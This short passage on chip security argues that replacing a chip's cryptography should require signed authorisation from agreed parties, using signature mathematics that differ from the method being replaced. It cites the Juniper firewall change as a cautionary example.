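A chip's ability to replace its cryptography also needs protection, as the change to Juniper's firewalls shows. The chip should accept a new method only if the agreed parties have authorised it with a signature. That signature should be based on different mathematics from the method being replaced, because a broken method cannot safely be used to authorise its own replacement. The parties would therefore have to install both signature methods before the chip is sold.
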